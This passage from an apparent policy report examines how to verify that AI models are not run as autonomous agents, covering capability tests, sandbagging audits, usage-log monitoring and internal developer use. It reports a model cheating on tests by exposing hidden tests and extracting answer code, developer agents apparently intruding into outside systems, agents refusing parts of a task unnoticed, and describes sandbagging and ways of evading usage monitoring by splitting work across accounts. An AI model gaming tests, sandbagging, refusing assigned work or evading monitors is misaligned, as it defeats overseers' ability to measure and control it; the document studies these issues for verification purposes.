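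METR (2026) estimated in January that measuring performance at 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths. The same arithmetic applies, since 3/300 is 1%. METR added that far fewer than 1% of the tasks can be faulty if the measurement is to work. For a verifier, the most dangerous faulty tasks are those nobody can pass, because a model's failure on them looks like evidence that it complies.

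Even a very large test gives a bound only for tasks like the ones in it, run with the same scaffold and instructions, so the 3% doesn't apply to kinds of task that nobody thought to include. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that a model that can almost do the parts of a task may learn what it lacks from material in its prompt, so it isn't very reassuring when a model only narrowly fails.

### METR's time horizon

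The best-known measure of how well models work alone is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced. They began by timing skilled people on most of their 170 tasks. The shortest took a few seconds, such as picking out a script from a list of file names. One of the longest, at eight hours, was to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. The researchers then had each model attempt each task about eight times in a scaffold, and fitted a curve to the results:

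*P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)*

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *β* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The value *h* is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives one half when *t = h*.

A model's horizon measures how hard the tasks it can do are, not how long it can work alone, and models usually finish those tasks much faster than people. A model can also complete some tasks longer than its horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that a model's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes four times out of five, was between a quarter and a sixth of its 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes would fit that pattern. The formula would give it a 12% chance of completing a 20-hour task, so a verifier who certified that it couldn't do work lasting several days would be wrong for about one such task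 in eight.

The estimates are also imprecise. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. In March, METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about seven. The set contained only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had few left that could show its limit. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. A test can put an upper bound on a model's ability only if the model fails some of the tasks, so the test becomes less useful to a verifier as models improve.

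The horizon is also a poor measure of generality, because METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's January article reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. A model could therefore be well above a legal limit in one field and well below it in another.

### Three horizons for one model

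In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it used interim submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

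| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. That judgment may well be right, but a verifier enforcing a tool-only rule this way would be relying partly on scores from the company under inspection. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's report before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

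METR's usual scoring makes sense for measuring whether a model can do a programmer's job, but less sense for checking a tool-only rule. A model that takes many steps to find hidden files is acting autonomously, even though it is breaking the rules of the test, so a verifier would probably need to report such attempts separately.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a new set of results that METR published on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks, which should raise the limit of what it can measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task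 length doubles every 3.6 months.

The models did worse on open-ended work. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. A developer might cite this as evidence that its model still needs people to direct it, though, as with other failures, better elicitation might change the result.

Some critics think the tests also overstate what models can do. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate the length of task that models can handle in real research. If he is right, a verifier has to be careful with successes as well, because a model that passes a test may still fail at an equally long job in an office, where the goals are vague and nobody has written a program to check the result.

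### One model, two harnesses

A harness is the scaffold that testers put around a model. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games.

With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit the context window. The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts, but the scores still differ when the settings match.

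| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At low effort, switching from the Standard harness to a better one raised the score from 17.5% to 98.0% without any change to the model's weights. At maximum effort, the better harness cost about $17,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard one. With the Standard harness, the model did worse at low effort than with no reasoning at all, so testers can't assume that more reasoning effort always brings them closer to a model's best performance.

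OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar jump for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness. OpenAI investigated because it was puzzled that a model that had solved open problems in mathematics scored so low.

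A company that sells a model has a strong incentive to find out why it did badly in a test. Under a tool-only rule, the company would benefit from a low autonomy score, so it would have no reason to tell the verifier that a test setting was wrong. Legislators could require developers to hand over the scaffolds they use themselves, which would remove the most obvious gap in the testing. The verifier would still need its own engineers to look for better scaffolds.

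### Models that recognise a test

A test is a poor guide to a model's behaviour elsewhere if the model can tell when it is being tested and acts differently. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in *EvalDetectBench* by showing models 746 records of conversations and agent sessions, some from tests and others from real use, and asking a few questions about which was which.

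The 12 models reached AUCs between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. Within each of three companies' families, the newest model scored highest. Li and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the model's rate of mentioning that it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training.

Testers can't rely on a model to mention that it suspects it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters. They could distinguish test prompts from real users' messages fairly well using the models' activations, the numbers inside a model as it processes text. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that it had noticed a test, and the internal signal predicted very poorly which answers would show one. They also mention an outside evaluator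 that declined to say whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model referred to being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises some of the evidence against a large effect. Sheshadri and colleagues found a difference in compliance of more than 1% in only five of 25 models, and Knecht and colleagues found that models' remarks about being tested have little connection with what they then do. Models also seem to be more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests. This evidence doesn't justify assuming that today's models routinely hide their ability to work alone, but a verifier couldn't rule it out for a particular model.

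A tool-only rule would give more reason to worry about the developer, because a company whose model is too capable to be legal could train it to do badly whenever it seems to be under inspection.

### Training a model to show what it can do

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could catch this kind of deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging. One team prepared five models. It trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and gave harmless models odd habits to confuse the auditors. The other team spent 160 hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labeling all three harmless models as sandbaggers.

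The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They still classified only two of the five correctly, but training on a single correct example of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Training on examples of other tasks didn't work, so a verifier would need examples close to the ability it suspected. For an autonomous general agent, those examples would be recorded sessions from many kinds of long task.

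This method was unreliable for detecting deception because it sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too. This matters less for a tool-only rule, which concerns what a model can do, not whether anyone hid that ability. Aguirre's test for autonomy includes systems that someone can easily make autonomous. If a model starts completing long tasks after seeing one example, it should count as such a system, whatever its developer intended.

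But with enough training, the verifier would be building an agent instead of uncovering one, as the Abu Dhabi institute did by imitation alone. Legislators would have to limit further training and count any ability that appears within the limit as already present. A limit of 10²⁰ operations, for instance, would be about a third of what Amazon's first agent stage used. Any such figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but both sides would know in advance how much training the verifier would try.

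The results of Taylor and colleagues may be too favourable to this method. Both sandbagging models in the final game came from the same base model. The researchers also warn that models with an artificial password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for reasons of their own. The tests had clear correct answers, unlike much of the work people would want an agent to do. Barnett and Thiergart write that testers can't supply correct examples of something no person knows how to do.

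### Looking inside and removing capabilities

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might find a hidden ability without training the model further. Recent results are promising but narrow. An earlier comparison of methods found that altering a model's activations did not bring out hidden abilities. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that, on models with password locks, altering activations more selectively worked as well as further training. However, the changes that unlocked models trained to underperform did not work on models merely instructed to underperform, or vice versa.

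Activation probes, which are meant to detect deception rather than undo it, have a similar weakness. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites evidence that their accuracy varies from model to model and that they don't transfer well between types of deception. A verifier using either method would have to guess how the developer had hidden the ability. For now, these methods can justify further testing of a suspicious model, but a clean result is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

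A developer could also try to remove a model's ability to act as an agent, but removal is hard to verify for the same reason as absence: the evidence for both is that the model fails. Taylor and colleagues warn that shallow methods may only suppress an ability, accidentally creating a sandbagging model.

The obvious check is to retrain the model and measure how much work it takes to restore the ability. If the ability returns after a few examples, the developer only hid it. If restoring it takes as much computation as training another model to the same level, the removal is durable for most practical purposes. For results in between, legislators could again use the budget for further training.

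The ability to act autonomously may be especially hard to remove without making a model less useful as a tool, because an assistant needs many of the same individual actions to answer questions about code or plan a journey. The developer would have to keep those actions and remove the ability to combine them reliably over a long task, and further training might restore that ability.

### Safety margins and repeated tests

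If a test can't establish a model's exact limit, a verifier could require the model's measured ability to stay well below the legal line. METR has made judgements of this kind. It estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning that the model would complete about half of the tasks that take human experts that long. METR considered the model a low-risk step beyond GPT-5, which it had already examined.

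If a law drew the line at tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have been below it by a factor of about 60. If horizons double every four months, models would close that gap in about two years. Starting from GPT-5.6 Sol, they would reach the line in about 15 months if its horizon was 11.3 hours, or about five months if it was 71 hours. If METR counted cheating as success, GPT-5.6 Sol would already be over the line.

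The margin also has to cover any capabilities the testers failed to elicit. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores can't be converted into hours, but they show that changing the harness can matter more than several months of progress in models, so a five-month margin would be hard to defend.

Regular testing could detect when a model is approaching the threshold for autonomous action. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they more than triple in half a year, so annual tests would be too infrequent. METR says an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, which would make quarterly tests feasible for a few developers. Barnett and Thiergart say such a schedule can fail if a dangerous ability follows its warning signs sooner than expected and appears between tests, or if it appears at the same time as the warning signs. A better scaffold can also make an existing model more capable immediately,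 so the schedule should include retesting older models.

### The claim a test can support

No feasible number of failed attempts would justify saying that a model cannot act autonomously. *Declare and Justify* (2024), an earlier paper by Barnett and Thiergart, argues that safety claims based on tests depend on many assumptions, which developers should state and defend. For a tool-only rule, a test report might read: "The testers used three named scaffolds, a million tokens per attempt and up to 10²⁰ operations of further training. The model completed none of 300 varied tasks that each take a skilled person one to five days."

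If the tasks were a fair sample, this would be good evidence that the model could complete no more than about 1% of similar tasks under those conditions. Another team could check the result, or try a fourth scaffold and a larger training budget. The more effort the first team had made, the harder its finding would be to overturn, but a single genuine success on such a task would show that the model had some of the ability.

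For the strongest general models, a verifier may not need to establish that the model cannot act autonomously. If GPT-6 Astra can complete a week's worth of software work, tests can already show that it has much of the autonomy a tool-only rule would forbid. The harder cases would be smaller or deliberately limited models that developers offer as tools. A developer could truthfully report that such a model failed every test of autonomy, and the verifier would still have to monitor what it did in use.

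## What usage records reveal about autonomous agents

Testers can't rule out that a model is able to act autonomously. But running a model as an agent requires calling it repeatedly, and the company that hosts it normally records each call. A verifier could search those records for forbidden use, whatever the capability tests found.

### What a provider records

For each call, a provider typically stores the account, the time, the model, and the number of tokens that went in and came out. It may also keep the text. In an agent loop, the scaffold resends the growing history with every call. If call *k* has an input of *Cₖ* tokens, produces *oₖ* tokens and leads to a tool result of *rₖ* tokens, the next input is

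*Cₖ₊₁ = Cₖ + oₖ + rₖ.*

In the provider's records, an agent loop is therefore a series of inputs in which each contains the one before.

Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, studied 121 million calls from four Microsoft products without looking at any text. A research agent made 9.4 calls for each message from a user, compared with 2.5 for a chat assistant. The agent's median session had 13 calls, and the assistant's had three. By the thirtieth call, the agent's median input had grown from about 10,000 tokens to 68,000, or roughly 2,000 tokens per call.

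*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside the companies that sell the agents, found similar growth. It collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The input grew in at least 99% of the steps that followed a tool result. Occasionally it shrank sharply because the scaffold had replaced a long history with a summary. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that the tasks with the longest inputs were not the ones with the most turns, so a verifier would have to measure both input length and the number of turns.

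The time between calls is of limited use for telling agents from people. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) cites traces in which the median gap was near zero for agents and two to five seconds for people. But in Arya and colleagues' data, all four products had median gaps of 6 to 10 seconds. The chat assistant's software made about 60% of its calls without a new message, so its median gap is probably the time between two automatic calls, which is little indication of how long people took to type.

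Longer gaps between requests distinguish people from software better. In *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed 11.7 million requests on a platform run by the Chinese company Ant Group. The longest tenth of intervals exceeded 309 seconds when linked to a user's message and 51 seconds in automatic tool loops.

Looking for night-time activity can mislead a verifier who is trying to find autonomous agents. On Ant Group's platform, people started tasks mostly during working hours, while software started them more evenly over 24 hours. But the tasks started by software were smaller, and 99% of them finished within about five minutes. People usually started the longest tasks. A search for night-time activity would therefore find many scheduled tasks and could miss an agent that someone started during the day.

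### Two accounts with 400 calls a day

Suppose two accounts each make 400 calls a day. On one, a support worker sends 160 messages to a chat assistant, which makes an average of 2.5 calls per message. On the other, an engineer gives a coding agent two instructions, one at 9 a.m. and one at 6 p.m. The agent makes 200 calls and takes about six hours for each instruction, because some of the software tests it runs are slow.

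Two permitted batch jobs also make 400 calls. One translates 400 product descriptions overnight. The other runs each of 80 customer reviews through a fixed sequence of five prompts, which extract the complaint, classify it, draft a reply, check the reply and translate it. The figures below are invented, but they follow the patterns in the studies.

| Measure | Support worker | Coding agent | Translation job | Review pipeline |
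|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from a person | 160 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Longest chain of connected calls without a new message | 5 | 200 | 1 | 5 |
| Input length | Grows slowly over a conversation | Grows by about 1,800 tokens a call, with a few sharp drops | Starts afresh with every call | Grows for five calls, then starts afresh |
| Median time between calls | 8 seconds | 8 seconds | 8 seconds | 8 seconds |
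| Longest tenth of gaps | Over 4 minutes | Over 50 seconds | Over 10 seconds | Over 10 seconds |
| Active hours | 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. | 9 a.m. to 3 p.m., 6 p.m. to midnight | 2 a.m. to 3 a.m. | 2 a.m. to 3 a.m. |

The engineer's account has 80 times as many calls per message as the support worker's, so this ratio easily distinguishes the two. But the batch jobs have no messages, so a verifier who counted only messages would consider them the most autonomous of the four. Chain length is a better measure, especially when combined with input growth.

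A pipeline with 30 fixed prompts would be harder to tell from an agent, because it would also have a long chain of calls and a growing input. The provider could compare several runs to tell them apart, since a fixed pipeline makes the same calls in the same order for every review, while an agent's next step depends on what its tools returned.

An account can also run many sessions in parallel. If the engineer's agent handed its work to 40 subagents that made ten calls each, no chain would be longer than ten calls, so the verifier would have to add up all the work that came from one instruction.

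None of these measures shows whether the coding agent is general. To judge that, a verifier would need to know the range of goals pursued and tools used on the account over weeks or months, which usually means looking at some of the content.

### What a threshold would have to specify

The use clause sketched earlier allows a model's output to pass through a tool and back five times without a new message. That limit is strict, given that Zhu and colleagues' coding agents averaged 10.8 tool calls per request, and one request in a hundred took 113 or more. A more permissive rule might read: "After each approval by an identified person, a system may take at most 50 actions and work for at most 30 minutes. It needs separate approval to spend money, send messages to outsiders, delete data or start other agents. The actions of all its subagents count towards the limit."

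The limit on actions would affect many more people than the limit on time. In the coding sessions, between 1% and 10% of requests involved more than 50 tool calls. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code's median turn, the time it works before it stops, was about 45 seconds. Even in January 2026, when the longest turns peaked, only about one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

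The clock would have to measure working time since the last approval, not the age of the session. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that sessions in three commercial applications spent far more time idle than working, partly because they were waiting for people.

"Approval" also needs a definition. Claude Code asks its user to approve each action by default, but the user can switch to automatic approval. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did it in more than 40%. A log that counted automatic approval as human approval would greatly overstate human control. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so automatic approval doesn't prove that nobody was watching.

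Anthropic argues that a law requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a stake in this question, but its figures give the argument some support. On the simplest tasks, 87% of tool calls had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex, where step-by-step approval is less practical. A limit on unattended work would mean less work for users than approving each step, though they could still approve without reading what the agent had done.

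The law would also have to name the fields that providers must record. *AgentLogs* (2026) shows that this is practical. In its collection, 99.9% of agent sessions on the code-hosting site GitHub have a record of what started them, such as a developer's comment, a failed automatic test or a security alert. But one of the four Microsoft products had an empty turn counter, so Arya and colleagues couldn't measure how many of its calls happened without a person.

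### What Anthropic's monitoring has found

Anthropic's study of autonomy sampled 998,481 tool calls from the interface that other companies use to build products on Claude, and analysed about 500,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude rated each sampled tool call for risk and autonomy. About 73% of the calls appeared to involve a person in some way, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Nearly half of the calls concerned software engineering.

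The estimate that 73% of the calls had human involvement is probably too high, because Claude sometimes counted a person as involved when there was none. At least a quarter of the calls therefore seem to have had no person involved, but many of the most autonomous actions were chores such as sending meeting reminders or checking that a system was still running. A verifier who treated every unattended call as a possible violation would have too many to investigate.

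The study described patterns over several months and wasn't designed to catch anyone. It also couldn't establish whether some actions were real. For example, an agent that ordered a financial trade may have been connected to a simulation.

The espionage campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is a better test of detection. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group connected Claude Code to ordinary security tools and used it against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

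The attackers divided the work into tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and claimed to be testing their clients' defences. The scale and persistence of the activity exposed them. At its peak, the system made thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any person could type them. It also took in large amounts of data and wrote little text in return, which suggested it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a reader.

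Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them. By then a handful of intrusions had succeeded. The report gives no start date, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the campaign ran before Anthropic noticed it, and it includes no logs for others to check. For verifying a tool-only rule, the case shows that a provider can recognise a very active agent loop after it has done some harm, but an agent that made one call a minute would have been much less conspicuous.

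*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares GTG-1002 with other accounts among 832 that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. GTG-1002 received the highest possible risk score, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many attack techniques. It differed from them in how it chained techniques together. Whether an account used the chat product or the coding agent did not indicate its risk. A tool-only rule would require Anthropic to detect autonomous work over many steps, and in June 2026 it was still developing signals for this.

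### Customers' privacy

Companies put source code, contracts and medical records into these systems, and many would object to an inspector reading them. But most of the measures in the example need only counts and times. Arya and colleagues used no text, and Zhu and colleagues removed the text from the sessions they published but kept its length.

Content can also stay hidden from human readers. Anthropic has Claude classify the activity and group similar cases, and staff see only the groups. A later privacy-preserving analysis by Anthropic covered about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people. Grouping works well for measuring trends but badly for finding one violator, because the system used in the autonomy study discards any group with too few customers. A verifier would probably need to collect counts from every account, then get access to the text of the few accounts that exceed the threshold,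 perhaps with a court's permission.

Promises to keep no content can also help users hide misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a research platform that used a service with such a promise to hide what its users were doing. Legislators could still allow these contracts but require providers to keep usage counts, which would show a long loop without revealing its subject.

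### Work split among accounts and providers

A scaffold could send each call through a different account. Anthropic already cannot reliably link separate requests from its business customers into sessions, even when nobody is trying to hide the connection.

Crudely splitting an agent's loop across accounts leaves a trace, because every input still contains the agent's earlier actions. A provider could hash the beginning of each long input and look for the same hash on other accounts. Rival providers could compare hashes without showing each other any text.

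Splitting an agent's work across accounts also costs money. Providers cache the processed history and charge about a tenth of the normal price to reuse it. In Zhu and colleagues' data, a typical step has about 119,000 tokens of cached history and 900 new ones. If each call went to a new account that had to process all of these tokens at full price, the input would cost about nine times as much. Changing accounts every five calls would still cost about 2.7 times as much. A well-funded violator could pay that, or avoid it by giving each account a separate task with a short summary, much as GTG-1002 divided its attack.

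Anthropic's recent cases show how far people will go to avoid detection. One operation to copy Claude's abilities made nearly three million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 900 exchanges a day per account, only about twice the number in the example. When Anthropic banned one set of accounts, the operation moved to another. In another case, a lone attacker used stolen access keys for a month, so the activity blended in with that of the keys' owners.

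Providers can respond by linking accounts through shared details, such as payment information and network addresses, and by asking suspicious customers to prove their identity. Anthropic uses such metadata to trace groups of accounts to one organisation. It also shares findings with other AI companies, which matters because some operations used several providers' models for different parts of the work. These methods find large networks, but the operators of the research platform regained access within days of being banned.

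### Models on a customer's own machines

Usage records can still exist after a model's weights are published, because a company that hosts an open model can keep the same records as the company that developed it. Ant Group's platform ran open models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Zheng and colleagues could still reconstruct who or what had started each task.

If a customer runs the model on its own chips, no provider sees the calls. Claude Code and Codex save a full log of each session by default, and other scaffolds could do the same. *SWE-chat* (2026) assembled almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Inspectors could ask for such logs, but a dishonest customer could delete them or use a scaffold that doesn't save any. Inspections of a developer's internal agents have the same weakness, because the developer holds the only records.

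A cloud company that rents out chips has records of who paid, how many chips they used and for how long, and roughly how much data went in and out. It doesn't normally see prompts, and it probably couldn't use power readings to tell an agent from a heavily used chatbot. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trains a large model that could assist cyberattacks. To help verify a tool-only rule, such a scheme would also have to cover domestic customers and inference.

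### Agent identifiers and logging law

An agent that buys things, sends messages or opens accounts leaves evidence with other companies, unlike one that works only inside its owner's systems. Agent identifiers would make that evidence easier to use. Chan and colleagues (2024) considered identifiers together with real-time monitoring and activity logs.

In one possible design, the operator registers each agent and receives a cryptographic key. The agent signs its requests with the key, and a bank or website can look up which model it uses and who is responsible for it. If an agent switched model providers, its identifier would stay the same, so a verifier could combine both providers' records.

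A violator would leave the identifier off, so the scheme would work only if important services refused automated requests without one. Those services would then need to recognise software posing as a person, though an agent that has to imitate human speed and working hours loses some of the advantage of being automated. A drawback is that a register of every agent and its actions would give whoever controls it a detailed view of what people and companies are doing.

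Current law requires much less. Once the relevant duties take effect, the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to log events automatically, and the companies that supply or use them to keep those logs for at least six months. These duties depend on what a system is for, so they usually would not cover a general coding agent. The Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models concern documentation and, for the most powerful models, serious incidents. No law appears to require a provider to record how many actions an agent takes between human approvals.

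## Whether a developer can prove that it runs no agents internally

Providers keep most of the usage records described so far because they have customers to bill. When a developer's own engineers run a model, there is no customer, no public product and no outside company with a copy of the log. A law could require the developer to log internal use in the same way, but the verifier would have only the developer's word that the log was complete.

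### Why internal use matters most

Developers usually use their newest models internally before selling them. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, from mid-August to late October 2026, and found staff working with unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October. A verifier who checked only public products would have missed all three.

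Internal agents can also help build the next model. Fortune (2026) describes this idea, known as recursive self-improvement, as models designing and building more capable models with little human intervention. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though this estimate is also very uncertain.

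Staff told METR that AI helps with most of this research, but that fully autonomous contributions are still rare. Much of the speed-up may therefore come from work that a tool-only rule would allow. But a developer that secretly handed more of the research to agents could build a better model, which would make better agents. Outsiders might learn of this only when the company released something.

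### How much work agents already do

On 17 September, Anthropic published figures on its internal use of agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. If that number held around the clock, the agents worked the equivalent of 90,000 eight-hour shifts a day.

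Anthropic also rated how far Claude had taken over its AI research and development, using a scale from Epoch AI, a non-profit research group. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of the work at AL4, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5.

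A tool-only rule would probably have to draw its line somewhere inside AL4. The engineer in the earlier example, who gave a coding agent two instructions a day and left it to work for six hours each time, would fit that level. Whether her use of the agent breaks the rule would depend on how often she checks its work and how wide a range of tasks it can take on. Anthropic's statement that nothing has reached AL5 would therefore not be enough to show that the company complied.

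OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices.

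People still directed much of the work. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher that needs less direction by March 2028.

Both companies produced all these figures themselves. Anthropic built its index from internal records such as messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, while OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether its agents succeeded. OpenAI says its measurements cover "most, but not all" use of coding agents, and Anthropic's count of 30,000 covers only one platform. Neither count would be enough for a declaration under a tool-only rule, because a verifier would be looking for the agents that nobody counted. *When AI Builds AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,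 describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

### What developers know about their own agents

A declaration can be false even if the people who sign it believe it. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely source, and it shut down the service that ran its training sandboxes until it had added restrictions. METR later counted about 1,200 agents. If OpenAI had declared on 19 July that none of its agents had attacked another company, the declaration would have been false, though the signers might have believed it. OpenAI learned only in August of a June intrusion into an Australian government portal.

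The Hugging Face attack is stronger evidence against relying on a developer's declarations about how its agents behave than against relying on its declarations that it runs none. OpenAI knew that it was running agents, because it had set them a cybersecurity test, but it didn't know what they were doing. A company in the same position that had promised to run no such agents would have known that it was breaking its promise.

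Even so, a developer could lose track of how many agents it has, because agents can start further agents. OpenAI's figures on how many agents a researcher runs at once include these subagents. A rule that allowed supervised agents but limited their number or how long they run unsupervised would depend on details that a company can get wrong.

Developers also make more ordinary mistakes. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic summarised a staff survey about automated research. METR (2026) found in May that the summary had counted a missing answer as a "no", and considered the survey weak evidence in any case. METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report understated how much research was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group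 says*. Webull, an investment platform, summarised another case in which Claude agents refused to do parts of a task and nobody at Anthropic noticed until a manual review three days later.

These cases don't suggest that the companies were hiding agents, so a verifier who finds an error in a declaration can't assume bad faith. For the same reason, a dishonest developer could plausibly claim to have made an honest mistake. Legislators could reduce this ambiguity by requiring developers to correct a declaration within a few days of finding an error and to keep evidence of how they found it.

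### What a proof would take

To show that it runs no forbidden agents, a developer would first need an inventory of every copy of every capable model, including unfinished checkpoints, experimental versions and compressed copies. The developer could give the verifier a hash of each file, but an engineer could change a single weight and get a model with a different hash and nearly the same abilities. The developer would therefore also have to control access to the weights. For example, it could keep all weights encrypted, release the keys only to approved servers, and require two people to approve any copy that leaves those servers.

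Those servers would log every internal call, whoever made it. An agent loop would produce the same patterns in these logs as in a provider's records. Inspectors would also need the logs of internal tools, because an agent that edits code or starts an experiment leaves a record there, which should match the server logs.

The verifier could compare the calls with the computing the chips performed, but this would catch only a large gap. Suppose a developer secretly runs 1,000 agents on a model with 100 billion parameters, and each agent generates 50 tokens a second. At 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, the total is

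*1,000 × 50 × 2 × 10¹¹ = 10¹⁶ operations per second.*

At the chip speed assumed in the compute accounts, that would take 25 chips. The real number might be ten times higher because chips spend time waiting for memory, but 250 chips are still only 0.25% of a site with 100,000. Running 30,000 hidden agents would take up to 7,500 chips, which compute accounting would be much more likely to detect.

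Verifiers need to watch more than a developer's most powerful model. In August, OpenAI moved its Astra model to more secure research environments because of its possible hacking ability. The share of chips that researchers used for Astra-class training experiments fell by 59% the following week, but increased work on other models made up for about 85% of the decline. The researchers were following the new restrictions and found other uses for the chips. A developer under a tool-only rule might similarly move its agents to an older model that the rule did not cover.

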